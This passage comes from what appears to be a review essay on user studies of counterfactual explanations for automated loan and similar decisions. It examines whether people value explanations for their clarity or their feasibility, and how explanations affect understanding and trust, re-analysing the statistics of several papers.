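Choudhury and colleagues report the second and third figures correctly. The confusion seems to come from Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, who describe the 7% in their summary as the share of methods that anyone had tested on users. Later in the same paper they describe it as the share that had competed against alternatives. Röber and colleagues cite Delaney and colleagues for the claim that only 7% of papers include any type of user evaluation, which is too low. (Delaney and colleagues also give the first figure as 36 of 127 papers. That would be 28%, so the 127 looks like a misprint for 117.)

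The survey gives inconsistent figures for how many papers tested their own method, with 25 in one passage and 21% in others. About a fifth to a quarter of designers, then, had checked whether people could use their explanations. Far fewer had checked whether people did better with their method than with someone else's, which a bank would want to know before choosing one.

A newer count covers all of explainable AI, meaning any method for making AI systems' outputs understandable. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers in a large database. They then read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Only 128 of these, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation method with people.

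This is almost certainly a large undercount. The list of phrases did not include "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research. A search for Suh and colleagues' phrases would miss the abstract by Domnich and colleagues, even though it mentions both "user studies" and 206 "human participants". *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) found 124 papers with user studies of explanations just in recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products. Some of those papers may not use the label "explainable AI", but the whole field is very unlikely to have produced only four more.

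Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. The true figure could be higher. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. The 2021 survey of counterfactuals found nearly the same share in a different sample, so one in five is a more believable estimate than one in a hundred.

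Suh and colleagues found problems in the 128 papers that are more worrying than the count. Many researchers used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. Researchers often asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared their own method with an obviously worse one.

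## Whether people judge explanations by their clarity or by their feasibility

Explanation A gives the 65-year-old the main reason for the refusal, and Explanation B gives them something to do. If applicants preferred B, it might be because they could act on it or because they found it easier to follow, and a bank that asked only which letter they liked better couldn't tell which. Several teams of researchers have therefore asked people to rate the qualities of an explanation separately. Their results mostly favour feasibility over clarity, but their tests of clarity were much weaker.

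### Thirty scenarios and eight ratings

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, built a dataset called CounterEval by asking 206 people on Prolific to rate 30 counterfactual explanations each. In one, a 31-year-old at increased risk of diabetes would have had to reduce their glucose level from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin level from 160 to 181 to lower the risk. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability and fairness, and said whether it was too simple or too complex. The task took 42 minutes on average.

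The researchers deliberately included bad explanations. Some required a pay rise of €10,000 where others required €1,000, some required people to lower their level of education, and some changed linked facts, such as hours of study and average grade, in conflicting directions.

Domnich and colleagues then dropped ten people who had failed several quality checks and used the other 196 people's ratings to predict satisfaction. The best-fitting equation was

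$$\text{satisfaction} = 0.18 + 0.36F + 0.36T + 0.17C + 0.08X + 0.07K + 0.02E - 0.07U$$

where *F* is feasibility, *T* trust, *C* completeness, *X* complexity, *K* consistency, *E* fairness and *U* understandability. Three extra marks for feasibility would raise predicted satisfaction by about 1.1. Three extra marks for understandability would lower it by about 0.2.

Taken on its own, understandability rose with satisfaction, as the other ratings did. Its sign is negative only when the equation holds the other six ratings constant, so the minus sign doesn't mean that people dislike clear explanations. The sign may change because some people rate everything highly. A high understandability rating would then partly identify a generous rater, and the equation would correct for that generosity.

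All seven ratings together explained 76% of the variance in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust still explained 58% on their own. Domnich and colleagues take this as a sign that the other qualities matter too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people who found an explanation feasible also tended to find it complete and consistent. When feasibility and trust were removed, the weight on completeness rose from 0.17 to 0.41 and the weight on consistency from 0.07 to 0.32, probably because these two ratings were correlated with the missing ones.

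Domnich and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among the ratings. A loading shows how closely a rating follows a dimension, and its square is the share of the rating's variance that the dimension accounts for.

| Rating | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
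| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

Feasibility and trust both load on the first factor, along with most of the other ratings. The second factor consists almost entirely of understandability and explains 85% of the variance in that rating (0.92 squared).

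People seem to judge clarity and feasibility somewhat separately, but the method Domnich and colleagues used exaggerates the split. Varimax rotation, a common technique, keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each rating towards as few of them as possible. The correlation that the loadings imply between two ratings can be found by multiplying the pair's loadings on each factor and adding the results. For feasibility and understandability, this gives 0.78 × 0.37 + 0.15 × 0.92 − 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.42, compared with 0.68 for feasibility and trust. Understandability ratings were therefore less closely correlated with feasibility than trust ratings were, but the correlation was still moderate.

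### What the participants were asked

In CounterEval, understandability refers only to whether the phrasing is clear, and trust refers only to whether the participant believes the suggested changes would work. Participants in the diabetes scenario read that normal insulin levels run from 16 to 166, but the advice would take the person above that range. A participant could understand every word, rate the explanation 6 out of 6 for understandability, and still have no idea why it recommended more insulin.

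The satisfaction question is similarly slanted, because the researchers defined a satisfying explanation as one that effectively shows how to reach a different outcome. An explanation can hardly do that if the change is impossible or wouldn't work, so the definition itself made feasibility and trust more likely to predict satisfaction. The sample question that Domnich and colleagues print even defines completeness as being sufficient to explain how to achieve the desired outcome. None of the eight ratings covers whether the person now understands why the model decided as it did.

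Explanation A would score poorly in this survey on feasibility, on fairness because it names a sensitive characteristic, and on satisfaction because it shows no way to a different outcome. The survey has no question where an applicant could say they were grateful to learn the real reason.

The researchers also deliberately left out badly worded explanations so that participants could judge the other qualities. They used the understandability question mainly to identify people with poor English. Across the 30 scenarios, average ratings ranged from 1.34 to 5.11 for feasibility, but only from 3.92 to 5.58 for understandability.

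A quality that hardly varies can't predict much. Suppose clarity and satisfaction have a correlation of *r* across explanations of every kind, from lucid to hopeless. If a study includes only fairly clear ones, so that the spread in clarity shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation falls to

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

The scenario averages in CounterEval had a standard deviation of 1.15 for feasibility and 0.51 for understandability. If clarity would naturally vary as much as feasibility does, the ratio of its observed to its natural standard deviation, *u*, is 0.51 / 1.15, or 0.44, and a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.40. Domnich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically vary clarity and may have underestimated its role.

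Other researchers could easily repeat this gap in their own work. Domnich and colleagues trained language models to predict whether people's average rating would be low, medium or high, so that designers could test new methods without recruiting anyone. The best models were right 85% of the time overall. One of them was right every time about understandability, but no scenario had a low average for understandability, so the model was never tested on a confusing explanation. The user study in *iFlip* (2026), a paper on rewriting texts so that a model classifies them differently, uses the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and feasibility but not understandability.

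### Computed scores and a single impression

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven of the scores that designers compute for counterfactual explanations with people's opinions of them. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how overweight a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each received about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged these into an overall quality score.

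Only one of the seven had a significant correlation with overall quality when they pooled the three datasets. Its name is "trust score", but it has nothing to do with human trust. It compares the altered profile's distance from known cases in two classes:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

If an altered loan application were 0.30 away from the most similar approved applications and 0.45 away from the most similar refused ones, its trust score would be 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. A higher score means the altered application is more typical of approved ones. The trust score had a correlation of 0.31 with people's opinions of overall quality, so it accounted for a little over 9% of the variation in those opinions. The other six scores, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations below 0.1.

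Pooling the data hid large differences between topics. For mushrooms, participants gave higher marks to counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes, and some of these correlations were strong (up to 0.64 in size). For obesity, they preferred counterfactuals that altered more of the features the model relied on. For heart disease, no score made a significant difference. (Lower numbers meant better ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues don't state that they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. Their reading assumes that they did. Otherwise every preference would point the other way, though the topics would still disagree.)

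Combining the scores helped little. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of them with five types of statistical model. On average, every type predicted people's ratings worse than guessing the mean. The best result they highlight explained 33% of the variance in satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, but some of that success was probably luck, because there were only 25 of these counterfactuals and so many combinations to choose from.

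Designers therefore can't assume that minimising the number of changes will make an explanation clearer or more satisfying to people. But the study had too few counterfactuals per topic to detect correlations below about 0.5, so weaker links may exist.

Liedeker and colleagues also found that the five human ratings, including understandability, varied together, with a single dimension accounting for 74% of their variance. This seems to contradict CounterEval, where understandability was distinct from the other ratings. The results differ partly because the questions did. Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the explanation was understandable, which is broader than asking about its phrasing, and they didn't ask about feasibility. Their result shows that people hardly separate clarity from plausibility, detail and satisfaction, but it can't show whether they separate clarity from feasibility.

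The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Domnich and colleagues think people form one overall impression of an explanation and rate its individual qualities to match. Five of their seven ratings fit this account, and understandability partly fits it. In both studies, understandability also had the best and least varied ratings of the qualities that participants rated on the same scale. Liedeker and colleagues presented every counterfactual in the same table format, with the changes highlighted and a short description, so participants never saw the same content presented both well and badly.

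### Five banks refuse a loan

*Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024) provides a more direct test of what happens when a bank changes its letter than ratings of many unrelated scenarios do. The 138 participants, about half of whom had applied for a bank loan before, imagined that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had turned them down. The letters were almost identical, but one gave no reason and two gave a reason code, either "due to insufficient bank balance" or "due to insufficient monthly income". The last two said that the applicant would have a better chance with either 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan.

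Participants read all five letters in random order and rated each on scales from 1 to 5. Perceived actionability measured whether they would know what to do differently next time, and "informational justice" measured whether the explanation was reasonable and adequate. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical models.

| Letter | Actionability | Fairness | Informational justice | Attractiveness of the bank |
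|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Reason code (average of two) | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.72 |
| Earn 10% more | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.20 |
| Borrow 10% less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.00 |

Getting any reason at all made the biggest difference. A bare reason code raised fairness ratings by 0.89 points, and advice added another 0.32 on average. Although the reason codes mostly explained the decision, they also nearly doubled the actionability rating. A code such as "Insufficient monthly income" at least identifies the problem the applicant would need to address.

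Advice had a clear further benefit, which supports the recourse-first view. But Langer and Valera point out that the advice letters also revealed more about how the system worked. An applicant who reads that 10% more income would help learns what to aim for and roughly how close the decision was. The experiment can't show whether people appreciated the goal or the extra information about the decision. The comparison was also less exact because one reason code mistakenly named the bank balance instead of the loan amount.

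The two advice letters were better matched, since both named one feature and a change of 10%. People thought it would be easier to borrow less than to earn more, as Langer and Valera had expected. But advising people to borrow less made no significant difference to fairness or either measure of justice, and it made the bank less attractive. Langer and Valera suggest that people who ask for a certain sum have a reason to want it, so advice to borrow less doesn't give them what they came for, even if it is feasible.

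Langer and Valera did not measure trust. Their participants also compared letters side by side, which may have magnified small differences, as it seems to have done in Binns and colleagues' study.

### Steps, causes and reasons

The questionnaire in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, by Singh, Miller and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two qualities because it has a question for each. People rate whether the information:

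1. is clear and easy to understand
2. helps them understand the reasons for the decision
3. is relevant to their circumstances
4. is socially appropriate
5. lets them spot and correct misunderstandings about their situation
6. lets them identify at least one feasible action
7. lets them break an action down into explicit steps

Singh and colleagues tested this with 165 workers on Mechanical Turk, using three types of explanation: prototypes, plain counterfactuals and directives. A prototype describes a typical case, such as a successful applicant who is 41, earns $60,000 and owes $10,000. A directive adds actions for reaching the counterfactual. One group of participants saw the explanations in pairs and picked the more actionable one. They ranked directives first, then counterfactuals, then prototypes. A second group rated the explanations with the questionnaire. In each group, some participants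 judged explanations about loans and others judged explanations about employees who might resign.

Singh and colleagues' tests don't support the claim in their discussion that clarity helped to set directives apart from counterfactuals. Answers to the first question, about clarity, did not differ significantly between the two types for loans (*p* = 0.82) or for employees (*p* = 0.87), although both types differed from prototypes. Only the last question, about explicit steps, distinguished directives from counterfactuals in both tasks. People apparently found the two equally clear but still saw that directives told them more about what to do. This is some of the better evidence that people can judge clarity and actionability separately.

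In the loan task, people who read directives said they understood the reasons for the decision better than people who read counterfactuals did. Directives add actions to take, but no information about the model. Having a plan may make people feel that they understand the decision, which would make self-reported understanding a less reliable measure of actual understanding. The effect did not appear in the employee task, where participants played a supervisor and the advice concerned someone else.

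In both tasks, participants answered the question about feasible actions similarly for directives and counterfactuals. One participant explained that most people already know how to improve a credit score. So for familiar decisions, a plain counterfactual may be nearly as useful as a directive.

In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022) had people choose between counterfactual explanations. For example, someone with heartburn could learn that they wouldn't have it if they had less stomach acid, which is the direct cause, or if they had eaten a banana, which is something they could do. The 49 participants made 637 such choices about heartburn, car accidents and loans. The researchers then asked them which factors they could change most easily, and used each person's answers to determine which option counted as more actionable for that person.

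People found the more actionable explanation more useful in 402 cases, or 63%. For loans the figure was 57%, which just missed statistical significance. Butz and colleagues had expected direct causes to be harder to act on, but for loans the participants often thought the reverse. Of the 111 times they chose the more actionable loan explanation, it was also the more direct one in 73. Designers who rely on their own sense of what applicants can do may therefore be wrong. The choices show that people often find a remedy more useful than a cause, but they don't compare feasibility with clarity, since "less stomach acid" and "a banana" are equally easy to understand.

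Judgments of clarity and feasibility followed the same pattern in a comparison of two search methods. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden showed 135 people explanations from Wachter and colleagues' original method and from a newer one called CARE, which kept gender and race fixed and did not let age fall. They asked how well each explanation showed what had to change and, separately, whether the person could realistically act on it. CARE did better on both questions for students predicted to fail a course. For people predicted to earn less than $50,000, the methods did not differ significantly on either question.

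The original method often changed nothing except age. It suggested that students become younger, which is impossible, and that low earners become older, which takes no effort. Spreitzer and colleagues think this is one reason people didn't mind its suggestions about income. However, people always saw CARE's suggestions first, and CARE offered five while the original method offered one. People may have found CARE's explanations clearer because they had more information, or because they approved of the advice.

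### The same format after good and bad news

If people value counterfactuals for their advice, they should have little use for them when they already have what they wanted. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) provide a test of this in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, where people chose repeatedly between a counterfactual and a ranking of the features that most influenced the decision. In the first study, 216 people considered online adverts and loan refusals. In the second, 960 people considered a lender's decisions to grant or refuse loans for a laptop or a house.

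From such choices researchers can estimate how much each format adds to an explanation's appeal. In the usual model, the chance that an average person picks a counterfactual over a ranking, if the two are otherwise alike, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_c - v_r)}}$$

where *v<sub>c</sub>* and *v<sub>r</sub>* are the appeal of the counterfactual and of the ranking. When the lender had granted a laptop loan, counterfactuals scored −0.92 and rankings that listed points both for and against the applicant scored 0.87, so people would pick the counterfactual about 14% of the time. When the lender had refused it, the scores were −0.15 and 0.12, and the figure rises to 43%.

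According to Ramon and colleagues, counterfactuals are unpopular unless they follow a negative outcome, but a refusal only made them about as popular as the alternatives. They were not significantly more popular than feature rankings in either study. For adverts, people preferred a ranking of the features that favoured showing the advert.

Counterfactuals appeal to people more after a refusal, even though the format is the same. The wording is no clearer, so something else must explain the difference. One plausible explanation is usefulness, since a counterfactual points a refused applicant towards getting a loan but tells a successful one how they could have lost it, which few people want to know. Ramon and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to think about positive cases, and after a refusal the counterfactual describes a success.

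The way the explanations were presented could explain why counterfactuals never did better than rankings. The rankings were more visual and some included numbers, while the counterfactuals were sentences that could contain a double negative. Participants were also choosing for a fictional customer. They usually preferred explanations with six features to ones with three, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want as few changes as possible. The exception was refusals of small loans, where the number of features made no significant difference.

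### Four groups and one sentence

CounterEval and Singh and colleagues' questionnaire both suggest that people can tell clear phrasing apart from feasible advice, though their ratings of the two overlap. People usually like an explanation better when it offers a remedy. But these studies don't show that feasibility matters more to people than understanding why the decision went against them, because none varied that understanding while keeping the advice the same.

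Clarity and feasibility can't be completely independent. If a letter told an applicant to reduce "variable D3" by 18, they couldn't say whether that was feasible. Researchers should therefore state the advice plainly to every participant and vary how much participants learn about the decision.

Our bank's scoring rule makes it fairly easy to vary feasibility and clarity separately. Take two 60-year-olds who each earn $40,000. One owes $12,000 and scores 97, and the other owes $30,000 and scores 70. Both would have scored 100 if they had owed $10,000, so the bank can send them the same sentence: "We would have granted the loan if you had owed $10,000." The first applicant would have to pay off $2,000 and the second $20,000. Half of each group would also read a short paragraph that explains the scoring rule in plain words. The other half would read a paragraph of the same length about how the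 bank stores applications.

| | Needs to repay $2,000 | Needs to repay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the scoring rule | feasible, reason explained | hardly feasible, reason explained |
| Reads about storage | feasible, reason not explained | hardly feasible, reason not explained |

The letter would also have to promise that the bank will use the applicant's current age for the next year. Otherwise, anyone who understood the rule would notice that they would lose five points on their next birthday, and would rightly think the advice less feasible.

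Each participant should get only one letter, to avoid side-by-side comparisons. They would rate its clarity and its feasibility, then rate how well it explained the refusal and how well it showed them what to do next, as two measures of satisfaction. To check that participants understood the rule, researchers could ask whether the bank would lend to a 50-year-old with the same income and a debt of $30,000. The correct answer is yes, since this applicant would score 120. A single question about trust in the bank would show whether clarity or feasibility affects trust.

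Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size formula, the experiment would need about 620 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either the rule or the size of the debt. It would need about 2,500 people to test whether explaining the rule helps more when the advice is feasible, still far fewer than Belton and colleagues recruited.

The design would also measure how much people's reaction to the news affects how clear they find the letter. Among the people who read about storage, those who have to repay $2,000 and those who have to repay $20,000 see the same words. If the first group finds the letter clearer, their ratings of clarity partly reflect their reaction to the news.

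## Whether clearer explanations raise understanding and trust

Ratings measure how clear people find an explanation, but not how much they learn from it. Several research teams have therefore tested whether people can predict what a model would do, and some also asked whether they trusted the model. Clearer explanations can increase trust through understanding only if they teach people more about the model and people who know more about it trust it more. There is better evidence that explanations affect understanding than that understanding affects trust.

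### Ranges instead of single values

VanNostrand and colleagues asked 252 American adults to imagine that an algorithm had rejected their loan applications. The algorithm used four facts: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants saw either point explanations or region explanations, laid out as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions of three kinds, with a bonus of up to $2 for correct answers:

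- Which of two changes, if either, would be more likely to get an application approved?
- Would the algorithm approve a new application?
- Which fact about an approved application would be most likely to cause a rejection if it changed slightly?

VanNostrand and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared. For two groups of similar size, this converts roughly to a difference in standard deviations:

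$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta_p^2}{1 - \eta_p^2}}$$

| Measure | Point | Region | Partial eta squared | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (0 to 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Self-reported understanding (0 to 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in predictions (0 to 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

A difference of 1.9 standard deviations is very large for this kind of research, partly because the people with point explanations did badly. Someone who guessed every answer would have scored about 4.3, assuming the researchers gave credit whenever a prediction was on the right side of the scale.

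Point explanations gave people little information for answering the third kind of question. The researchers wrote these questions by taking values inside the approved region and moving one of them close to its edge. Suppose our 65-year-old has since got the loan with an income of $90,000 and a debt of $4,800. Someone who had read the region explanation would pick debt straight away, because it gives a debt limit of $5,000. Someone who had read only Explanation B, which lists an income of $60,000 and a debt of $0, would have to guess.

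Participants' accounts of how they chose their answers fit this. Of the 125 people with point explanations, 45 judged an application by how close it came to the suggested values, a method that often fails. For example, our bank would refuse a 65-year-old who earns $60,000 and owes $1,000, even though they almost match B. It would approve one who earns $100,000 and owes $10,000, whose values are far from B. Of the 127 people with region explanations, 59 checked whether each value fell within its range, and only 14 relied on closeness.

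Checking ranges can mislead people too. The applicant with the $10,000 debt is outside the region and still gets the loan, because a region covers only some of the applications that would succeed. Someone who mistook the region's limits for the bank's requirements would be too pessimistic about which applications would succeed.

### The same information in a different form

As VanNostrand and colleagues point out, a region gives people all the information a point does, and more. Their comparison can therefore show that people who got regions learned more, but not that regions are clearer.

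Comparing the three layouts is a better test of clarity because their content was the same. Layout made no significant difference to tested or self-reported understanding, and for test scores a Bayes factor of 22 favoured no effect. But people with number lines took an average of 6.0 minutes over the questions, compared with 8.2 minutes for people with sentences. Ranges made people more confident when presented in sentences or tables, but not as number lines. The researchers deliberately kept the layouts similar, with the same colours and surrounding page, so a really confusing letter might still do harm.

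Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, also tried to keep the available information equal. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour to work out which features affected a result. The features had letters for names, so nobody could rely on what they already knew about loans or illness. Everyone could pick from the same ten cases and call up ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. One group used fixed search settings, and another had settings that the computer varied at random. A third group used sliders to set how readily each feature could change, and could also exclude features.

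The students with sliders did about twice as much exploring as those with fixed settings but learned no more from it. They scored 7.4 out of 10 on the test, and both other groups scored 7.7. They also reported the most frustration. The group with fixed settings rated its own understanding highest, at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for the group with sliders. Kölmel and colleagues think this may be an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complex system. (VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who felt they understood more did score higher, but their analysis seems to have pooled the two groups, and people with ranges were ahead on both measures.)

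With about 21 people in each group, the student experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It would have detected an effect as large as the one for ranges, but it might have missed a modest benefit. Scores were also high in every group, which left little room for improvement. Kölmel and colleagues varied who controlled the search, which is not quite the same as varying how clear the results were.

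Ranges probably helped mostly because they contain more information. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an earlier loan experiment in which people understood more after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one. To test whether the format also matters, researchers could give one group our bank's region and another group the same information as points. The second group would read four point explanations, one for each combination of an income of $75,000 or $100,000 with a debt of zero or $5,000, and a sentence saying that anything in between would also succeed. If people still did better with the region, the difference would be due to the format.

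### Questions the explanation does not cover

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, found much less encouraging results for counterfactuals. 400 French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter of them got no explanation. Another quarter saw the complete points table of a simple scoring model, which gave them 201 points when they needed more than 210. The rest saw either a bar chart of feature importance or two counterfactuals. According to the counterfactuals, the bank would have approved a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000, or one repaid in less than 12 months.

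Everyone then answered two questions on each of three topics, so the scores below run from 0 to 2.

| Topic | No explanation | Points table | Feature importance | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact counted for or against them | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the application | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen in other cases | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

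John-Mathews treats the first row as the test of understanding, and the counterfactuals made no significant difference to those scores (*p* = 0.3). But the two questions in that row were about the size of the instalments and the applicant's five years in work, and the counterfactuals mentioned neither. They did cover the loan amount and the repayment period, which the second row tested, and those scores more than doubled. These counterfactuals were also given as ranges, so using ranges doesn't help people with facts that the explanation leaves out.

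The third row is more worrying. People who had read counterfactuals did worse than people who had read nothing at predicting what would happen if they had life insurance or more past loans (*p* = 0.02). Yet they rated their ability to make such predictions higher, at 4.36 out of 7 compared with 3.93. John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else. Some people may instead have answered "I don't know" more often, which scored nothing, and the published averages don't separate those answers from wrong ones. Still, Explanation B could cause the same problem for our 65-year-old, because it covers income and debt and might leave them less alert to how being two years older will affect the decision.

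The points table did well on all three topics, which supports the case for banks publishing simple rules. But people might not use such a rule to challenge a bad decision. In Belton and colleagues' credit experiment, people who saw the exact rule were less likely to challenge bad reasoning than people who saw only a list of the available data.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new cases. Their 127 participants used an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the person's weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether their stomach was full. For each of 40 cases, participants guessed the app's verdict and then saw the right answer. One group also read a counterfactual, such as how many units would have kept the person under the limit. Another group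 read a causal statement, such as that the person was over the limit because they drank four units, and a control group read only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 more cases without help.

Across both rounds, people got 63.6% of answers right with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal statements and 59.0% with the bare verdict. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the control group was significant, and it comes to fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. (Warren and colleagues give its effect size as 0.22, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.6.)

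Whichever explanation they had read, people got better between the two rounds at judging cases by sex or a full stomach, which each had two possible values, but not by weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. By the same logic, an applicant might learn more from a counterfactual about renting or owning a home than from one about an income of $60,000, though nobody tested that.

Röber and colleagues found a similar limit in their house-price experiment. Each of the 236 participants got either no explanation, feature importance, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. (The abstract calls this a within-subjects design, which would mean that everyone saw all four conditions.) The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less. People first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's estimate and any explanation. For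 the next 20 houses they saw neither, and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate.

In the first round, people with interval explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation, an effect of 0.164 on a standardised scale. The effects of points (0.123, *p* = 0.079) and feature importance (0.097, *p* = 0.163) were not significant. But the effects of intervals and points are very close, and Röber and colleagues report that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. They therefore overstate the results when they write in their abstract that these "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other types.

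Smaller errors in that round are also weak evidence of understanding, because someone who copied the model's estimate without reading the explanation would have done well. The second round was a better test, and no other group did significantly better than the control group in that round at pricing houses or predicting the model's estimates.

Studies seem to disagree about whether counterfactuals help people understand decisions, mostly because they set different tasks. Counterfactuals helped a great deal when people could look up the answer in the explanation, but little or not at all when people had to apply what they had learned to new cases. On facts the explanation left out, they had no effect or made understanding worse. Applicants face all of these tasks at different times. They can look up the target they need to meet when the decision letter arrives, but two years later they have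 to judge a changed application against a rule they never saw.

The studies also had different kinds of participants. Kölmel and colleagues excluded students who failed a quiz about counterfactuals, and nearly everyone in the house-price experiment had a university degree. John-Mathews matched each group to the French adult population by age and gender, which probably gives a better idea of how well a bank's customers would handle the explanations.

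### Handing the estimate to the model

In the last round of the house-price experiment, people chose, for each of 30 houses, whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. Everyone started with 100 points and lost more the further each estimate was from the true price. The points affected their chance of winning a £50 gift card. Röber and colleagues treated choosing the model as a sign of trust.

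People with interval explanations chose the model significantly more often than people with no explanation (β = 3.989, *p* < 0.01). People with points or feature importance did not. The coefficient comes from a model of this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 3.989 \times \text{interval} + u_i$$

Here *p* is the chance that a person picks the model, *interval* is 1 for people with interval explanations and 0 for the control group, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is that person's general readiness to hand over the task. The terms for the other two explanations work the same way. Interval explanations multiply the odds of choosing the model by *e*<sup>3.989</sup>, or about 54. That would raise the share of estimates a person hands over from 10% to about 86%, or from 90% to nearly all of them.

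These figures compare people who start out equally ready to hand over the task. The group averages differ by less, because people who nearly always choose the model, or nearly always choose themselves, have little room to move or need a very large push to change. A coefficient this large probably means that many participants were at one of these extremes.

The effect also disappeared for half of the 30 houses, where the researchers hid three of the ten features. For those houses, people in every group chose the model more than half of the time, and at similar rates. Röber and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less when people are short of information. This makes the result hard to apply to loans, because applicants rarely know everything that a lender has considered.

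It is also hard to attribute the increase in reliance to better understanding, because the interval group had not been especially good at predicting the model. Women made smaller errors than men and chose the model more often. Röber and colleagues suggest that better understanding may have made women more trusting, but a general willingness to go along with the model would produce both results.

### How much trust ratings move

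Ratings of trust rise much less than test scores. VanNostrand and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the decisions made by the algorithm". Agreement was about half a standard deviation higher with regions than with points (partial eta squared of 0.055). Even if better understanding caused all of this increase, a gain of one standard deviation in test scores would have raised trust by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the increase may have come from the test itself. People rated their trust after answering 12 questions that were easy with a region but close to guesswork with a point, and they may have blamed the algorithm for their frustration.

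In Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust didn't follow understanding closely. On a scale from 8 to 40, trust averaged 26.2 for people who read counterfactuals, 23.1 for the control group, who read only the verdict, and 20.2 for those who read causal statements, even though the causal group did at least as well on the test as the control group. Warren and colleagues suggest that causal statements annoy people by repeating a fact they can already see.

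Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, collected 397 responses to a case in which a company had refused someone else a home loan. Each group of participants received all the information the previous group had, plus more. Participants rated the system's trustworthiness and its informational fairness, meaning whether they had received an adequate explanation of the decision, on scales from 1 to 5.

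| Information | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Plus the factors considered | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Plus the order of their importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

When people already knew what the system considered and what counted most, adding counterfactuals made them feel significantly better informed but didn't significantly increase their trust. The comparison with the first group is harder to interpret because those people didn't learn that the decision was automated but still had to rate an "automated decision system".

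These experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations raise trust, but much of the disagreement disappears when their results are on the same scale.

| Comparison | Difference in trust (standard deviations) | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Regions against points (VanNostrand and colleagues) | 0.5 | yes |
| Counterfactuals against the verdict alone (Warren and colleagues) | 0.4 | no |
| Counterfactuals against causal statements (Warren and colleagues) | 0.9 | yes |
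| All the information against the refusal alone (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 0.5 | yes |
| Counterfactuals on top of other information (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 0.1 | no |

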